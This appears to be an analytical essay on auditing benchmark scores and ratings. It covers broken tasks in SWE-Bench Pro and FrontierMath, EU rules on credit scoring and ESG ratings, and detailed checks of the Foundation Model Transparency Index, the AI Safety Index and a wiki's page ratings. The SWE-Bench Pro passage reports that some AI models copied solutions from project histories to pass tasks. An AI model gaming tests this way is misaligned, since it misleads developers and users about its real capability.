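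CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released. OpenAI audited that benchmark too. A first filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two separate reviews covered only those. The review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), while the review by engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). These figures leave out any faults in the other 445 tasks.

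The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the total. Some tests were lax enough to accept incomplete solutions. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

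Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* described an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the full set. The 42% may include less serious errors.

Neither auditor was fully independent. OpenAI's models compete on both programming benchmarks, and their failures look better for the company if the tasks turn out to be broken. Epoch AI reviewed its own work, and OpenAI supports the FrontierMath project. Still, there are some reasons to trust the programming audits. OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, and it published examples of flawed tests from the earlier benchmark that any programmer can check.

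### Independence, payment and access

A reviewer of the briefings shouldn't have written any of them, helped to design the rubric, or sold the organisation other services. The European Union's (2024) regulation on ESG ratings has stricter rules for the people who rate companies, and an auditor could borrow them. Someone who has worked for a company, or had certain other ties with it, in the past year may not influence its rating. Rating staff may not accept gifts from anyone the rating firm does business with, or take part in fee negotiations with the companies they rate.

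The organisation will often pay the reviewer, which gives a reviewer who hopes for another contract a reason to be lenient. A fixed fee, agreed before the audit and due whatever the result, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Payment per error found would give the reviewer a reason to be harsh. It would be better if the people who use the scores shared the cost and chose the reviewer, though they may be too scattered to organise it. Whoever pays, the contract should let the reviewer publish without the organisation's approval.

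Access to the records matters as much as money. The reviewer has to draw the sample from the whole record, because an organisation that selects the files can hide its worst work without falsifying anything. If sources are confidential, the reviewer can inspect them on the organisation's premises and publish only the results. The organisation should also have to produce each sampled record quickly, so that it has little time to invent one.

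### Appeals

An audit may never cover Briefing A, so its writer needs another way to get a scoring mistake corrected. The writer can appeal by naming the disputed verdict and supplying evidence, and someone who had no part in that verdict decides the appeal. The organisation publishes the decision with its reasons and corrects the score if necessary. If the error came from an unclear criterion or a faulty program, the organisation should also correct the scores of all other affected briefings, including those whose writers never appealed.

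Appeals reveal only wrongly failed claims, because writers don't report wrong passes. If Briefing A's writer appeals against all 12 failed claims and wins two, the score rises from 67 to 69.7, but nobody has rechecked the 18 passes, some of which may also be wrong. Over time, writers who appeal often would end up with higher scores than equally good writers who don't. To prevent this, the organisation could recheck a random selection of passes in every appealed briefing. It would have to tell writers in advance, and it should keep the number small enough that people with a good case aren't afraid to appeal.

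### Automated credit scores and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The law already requires an explanation for some scores. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, because it gave her neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor adequate reasons for withholding it. Another Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to do in practice.

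The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

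For the briefings, such an explanation would be "If claim 12 and its citation had been correct, your score would have been 69.8 instead of 67." A writer would learn more from that than from the formula. The ruling covers automated decisions based on personal data, so it wouldn't apply to a score for a policy document.

A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out national laws that always deny access when it would compromise a trade secret.

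The ruling lets a person understand and challenge one decision. It doesn't require the agency to show how often its scores are wrong, which would take an audit of many people's files.

### The EU regulation on ESG ratings

The EU's rules for ESG ratings go further in that direction. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/3005*, the regulation entered into force on 1 January 2025 and applies from 2 July 2026. The EU published more detailed disclosure rules on 28 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026). The law firm Linklaters notes that these rules took effect on 17 August but apply retroactively from 2 July.

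The supervisor is ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority. Under the timetable in ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, medium and large firms that wanted to keep issuing ratings had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026 and must apply for authorisation by 2 November. They may continue operating until ESMA decides on their applications. Small firms can use a lighter regime for three years.

Different people are entitled to different information under the European Union regulation:

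| Who receives it | What the rating firm must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | An overview of methods and data sources, what the rating is meant to measure, known limitations, any use of AI, how the firm charges clients, and its main conflicts of interest |
| Users and rated companies | The main indicators and how the firm weights them, more detail on data and estimates, and the reasons when a change of method raises or lowers a rating |
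| A rated company, before its first rating appears | At least two full working days' notice so that it can point out factual errors, with free access to the relevant data on request |
| ESMA, when it investigates | The firm's records, which it must keep for at least five years in a form that allows others to replicate and fully understand each rating |

The regulation also requires firms to publish separate environmental, social and governance ratings, and allows them to combine these into a single rating only if they disclose the weight of each. Disclosing the weights is useful, but Berg and colleagues found that differences in weights caused much less of the disagreement between agencies than differences in how they measured the same thing. Information about indicators would help a reviewer examine those measurement differences, but it goes to users and rated companies, while the public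 gets only the overview.

Rated companies and users of ratings can complain about data sources, factual errors, how a rating firm applied its method, or whether a rating represents the company fairly. Staff who helped determine the rating are not allowed to handle the complaint. But rating firms don't have to disclose trade secrets, so a company may not be able to see everything that lowered its rating.

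The European Union regulation therefore supports recalculation and evidence checks, at least by the supervisor. But ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities may not interfere with the content of ratings or methods, and firms must state clearly that a rating is their own opinion. ESMA can act against a firm that departs from its published method, but not against one that faithfully applies a poor method, provided the method meets the regulation's general standards. The Commission must evaluate the regulation by 2 January 2029, including whether this ban on interference has helped make ratings more reliable.

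## Three published ratings put through the checks

The four checks (recalculation, evidence checks, re-judging and design review) work on published ratings as well as on invented briefings. Of the three ratings below, the first comes from a research team that answers yes-or-no questions, the second from a panel of experts that gives letter grades, and the third from software. The checks test how far a reader can trace each rating to its sources, not whether it is fair.

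### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about the large models they build. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point or none on each indicator. Of the 100, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as training data), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

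The overall score is the total number of points, so anyone with the 100 verdicts can recompute it. The team never set weights for the subjects, but subjects with more indicators count for more. For example, a company can earn 12 points for how it acquires its data but only three for its accountability mechanisms.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66. One path down from that number looks like this:

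| Link | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 66 out of 100 |
| Dimension | "Upstream", the 34 indicators about inputs |
| Part of the dimension | Compute, with nine indicators |
| Criterion | Whether the company discloses how much computation the final training run used |
| Verdict | Presumably no point, because the company no longer discloses the amount |
| Evidence | What the company wrote about this indicator |
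| Source | The transparency report that the company submitted |

AI21 Labs disclosed the amount of computation (about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of the three in 2025.

Without the scorer's reason, a reader who sees no energy figure for AI21 Labs can only presume the verdict, because a company can sometimes omit a figure and still get the point. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. For several indicators, the team now gives the point if the developer states that it lacks the information and names the firm that has it. The team generally also gives the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer says so clearly. The team wrote a justification for every score, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), links to the companies' transparency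 reports and the data.

The last source in the trail is the company's own statement. That is mostly enough for this index, because the criterion is whether the company disclosed something. A published report can show that, but not whether the disclosure is true or useful. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported carbon emissions of between 2 and 300 tonnes, a 150-fold range.

### Who supplied the evidence and who could contest it

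Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team searched company websites, model documentation, research papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent ran the same search separately, and people checked its findings.

The comparison shows how easily a search can miss a disclosure. On average, the agent found more than the people on 13 indicators per company, and the people found more on eight. The agent was best at finding information scattered over many pages, while the people were better with long documents that needed careful reading. Using both helped, but both could still miss the same disclosure. Companies that write their own reports know where to look, but for these six, a zero may mean either that the company disclosed nothing or that nobody found the disclosure.

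Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 138, so their agreement rate was 89.4%. If both awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.78. This is good agreement for a rubric in which 55 of the 100 indicators were new, but the scorers may have shared the team's interpretation of unclear indicators.

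All 13 companies then received their scored reports and had a week to respond, and many followed up with emails and meetings. AI21 Labs gained the most from this stage, rising from 47 to 66. Some changes corrected or clarified the team's information, and others came from updated disclosures. The total of 66 doesn't show how many of the 19 points came from each. This matters to a reviewer because a corrected verdict means the first score was wrong, while a new disclosure means the company became more transparent because it was being scored.

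Wan and colleagues report an average gain of 9.71 points at this stage, which most likely covers only the seven companies that had submitted their own reports. Every company's change is a whole number, so an average over all 13 companies could be 9.69 or 9.77 but not 9.71. Among groups of up to 13, only a group of seven can produce that figure (68 ÷ 7). A reader who took it as the average for all 13 would misjudge how much the other six gained from the right to respond.

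Of 23 companies the team contacted, 16 didn't agree to submit a report. Among those that declined outright, one said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses. But the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers, so selling to businesses doesn't rule out this kind of transparency, though a particular company's contracts or competitors may make disclosure unusually risky.

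The paper also discloses that one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a role in October 2025 at Google, which the index rates. According to the paper, the team had finalised all scores before then, he left the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The search agent ran on a model from Anthropic, another rated company. The paper names the model, so a reviewer could repeat the search with a different one.

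### What the fall from 58 to 41 measures

The main result is a fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress. Readers can use the published numbers to break that fall into its components.

Part of it comes from which companies the team rated. The exact 2025 average is 40.69, so the 13 companies earned 529 points between them. Four of them were new to the index: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Without those 86 points, the other nine average about 49. So roughly half of the 17-point fall disappears when the newcomers are left out. (The 2024 average included companies that the team didn't rate in 2025, so even 58 and 49 don't describe the same group.)

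Another part comes from changes to the questions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter, for instance by no longer giving a point for a description as vague as "text generation". A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information. Meta's score fell by 29 and Mistral's by 37, but readers can't tell from the totals alone how much of each drop came from the company's behaviour and how much from the new rubric.

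The individual indicators can show real changes. For example, AI21 Labs published its training computation one year and withheld it the next. A reviewer could look for other real changes by comparing the two years on the nine unchanged indicators, although nine would be too few to support a new overall score.

### The AI Safety Index: from Anthropic's C+ to a system card

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index grades nine AI companies on their safety practices and has 37 indicators in six domains. The seven experts on its panel read the evidence collected for a domain and give each company one letter for the whole domain, without scoring the indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains.

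Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on the American scale on which an A is worth 4.0. Its six domain grades were:

| Domain | Indicators | Grade | Value of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |
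| Average of the letters | | | 2.55 |
| Published score | | C+ | 2.66 |

The letters average 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published score. All nine published scores are higher than the average of their letters, by between 0.06 and 0.31. This pattern fits rounding down, in which a company keeps a letter until its average reaches the next one. Rounding to the nearest letter could also produce a gap of 0.11, but it should raise some companies and lower others. The overall grades fit rounding down as well, since xAI received an F even though its score of 0.65 is closer to a D− (0.7) than to an F (0).

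If the institute does round down, Anthropic's domain letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. The published 2.66 is within that range, but nobody can recompute it exactly without the averages behind the letters.

Recalculation does expose one mistake. OpenAI's score is 2.28, but its grade is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the results text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the scorecard is right if grades are rounded down. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

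The evidence is easier to inspect at the indicator level. The risk assessment domain includes an indicator for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For Anthropic, the institute's grading sheet describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. It cites pages 15 to 25 of Anthropic's system card, the company's published document about a model's testing. A reviewer can open those pages and confirm the description in a few minutes.

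### Where the experts' judgement enters

The reviewer can't find out what those 11 experts contributed to the C+, because the indicator has no score of its own and the institute set no fixed weights within a domain. One panellist praised Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and deceptive behaviour. On the same domain, a reviewer commented that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Both remarks can be fair, but only the panellists know how much weight they gave each.

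The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell from a published letter whether the experts agreed. If three panellists gave a domain B, C+ and C−, their grades would average 2.33 and produce a C+, the same result as three grades of C+, even though the highest and lowest were more than a full grade apart.

One expert's judgement can decide an overall grade. If all seven experts had graded a domain for OpenAI and one had given a B instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by 1/7 of a point and the overall score by about 0.024, from 2.28 to about 2.30, where a C+ begins. Not every expert graded every domain, so a single grade often counts for more.

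The division of work among the experts also complicates comparisons between domains. The institute calls existential safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, the industry's weakest domain, and no company got more than a D+ in it. The plans may well be that weak, but the experts who graded this domain may also have been stricter than those who graded others. A reviewer could estimate the difference in strictness from each expert's grades across all domains. Without those grades, the ranking of companies within a domain is easier to trust than the ranking of domains, provided that the same experts graded every company.

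Publishing the grades under random labels would solve much of this, because readers would see the spread without seeing names. With only seven panellists, a distinctive pattern of grades might still identify someone. The institute could hide these patterns by drawing new labels for each domain, but readers could then no longer compare a panellist's strictness across domains.

### Criticisms of the AI Safety Index and the institute's replies

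One of the panel's own reviewers called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because much of it rests on benchmark results. The Future of Life Institute accepts this, and says that benchmarks should be treated as a minimum and that it plans to cover harms that are harder to measure. The latest edition added indicators for major safety incidents and military use.

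The institute also acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent. It defends letting them choose because they can then emphasise what they consider most critical. That is a reasonable defence of holistic grading, but it doesn't explain why readers can't see the grades the experts gave.

Ratings are also hard to compare between countries. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work under more binding rules and so have less reason to. The institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese law for each domain and let the experts decide how much it should count. It then wrote that Z.ai's rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the company. Readers therefore know that the law affected the rating but cannot calculate by how much.

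Two of the ten indicators for information sharing would also raise questions in a design review. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The endorsement may be relevant to safety, but it fits poorly under information sharing, because a company could disclose everything about its products and still oppose the ban.

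The companies supplied much of the evidence through their publications and their answers to the survey, which five of the nine returned. Journalism and outside research filled some gaps. The institute states that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The appendices include the survey answers, so a reader can at least see which statements came from the company. The Future of Life Institute's website gives an email address for corrections. A company can use it to dispute a fact in the grading sheets, but can't point to the verdict that caused its C if it disputes that grade.

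eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. They cover governance and transparency along with technical testing, so a buyer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe for a particular job needs other evidence.

### The Longterm Wiki's page ratings

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, uses software to rate its own pages. One page showed a quality rating of 48, four sub-ratings, and a note that its structure suggested a rating of 80.

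Showing both numbers is more informative than showing only the 48, because readers can see that two ways of assessing the page differ by 32 points. Both could be accurate, since a page can have the headings, tables and references of a good article and still be weak in substance. But the quality rating could equally be too harsh, and the numbers don't show which explanation is right.

The displayed figures also don't show how the 48 was produced. It could be a weighted average of the four sub-ratings, a separate judgement by a language model, or a figure entered by hand. A reviewer would need a scoring record to audit it, and it is unclear from the displayed figures whether the site keeps one.

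An outside reviewer could still measure schematic adherence from the ratings of a few dozen pages. A perfect fit would suggest that the site computes the overall number from the sub-ratings. If the reviewer could also run the software, a change test would be more direct. Adding headings and a table to a copy of the page, with no new information, should raise the structure figure and leave the quality rating near 48.

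### The three ratings compared

In the table, "not established" means the figures on the wiki page don't show whether the link or check is available. The Transparency Index gets "partly available" for its sources because the evidence for six companies came from websites and documents that can change. The Safety Index gets it for the same reason, even though its grading sheets cite page numbers.

| | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Longterm Wiki page rating |
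|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension scores | Available | Partly available: letters, without the averages behind them | Available: four sub-ratings |
| Written criteria | Available | Available | Not established |
| Verdict on each criterion | Available | Missing: experts grade whole domains | Not established |
| Evidence for each verdict | Available | Partly available: listed by indicator, but not tied to a verdict | Not established |
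| Sources in a fixed version | Partly available | Partly available | Not established |
| Aggregation rule | Available | Partly available: none from indicators to domain grades | Not established |
| Recalculation | Available | Partly available: only a range | Not established |
| Evidence check | Partly available: a zero may rest on an incomplete search | Partly available: the facts, but not their effect on a grade | Not established |
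| Re-judging | Available | Partly available: whole domains only | Partly available: a reader can rate the page, but not by known criteria |
| Review of the design | Available | Available | Not established |
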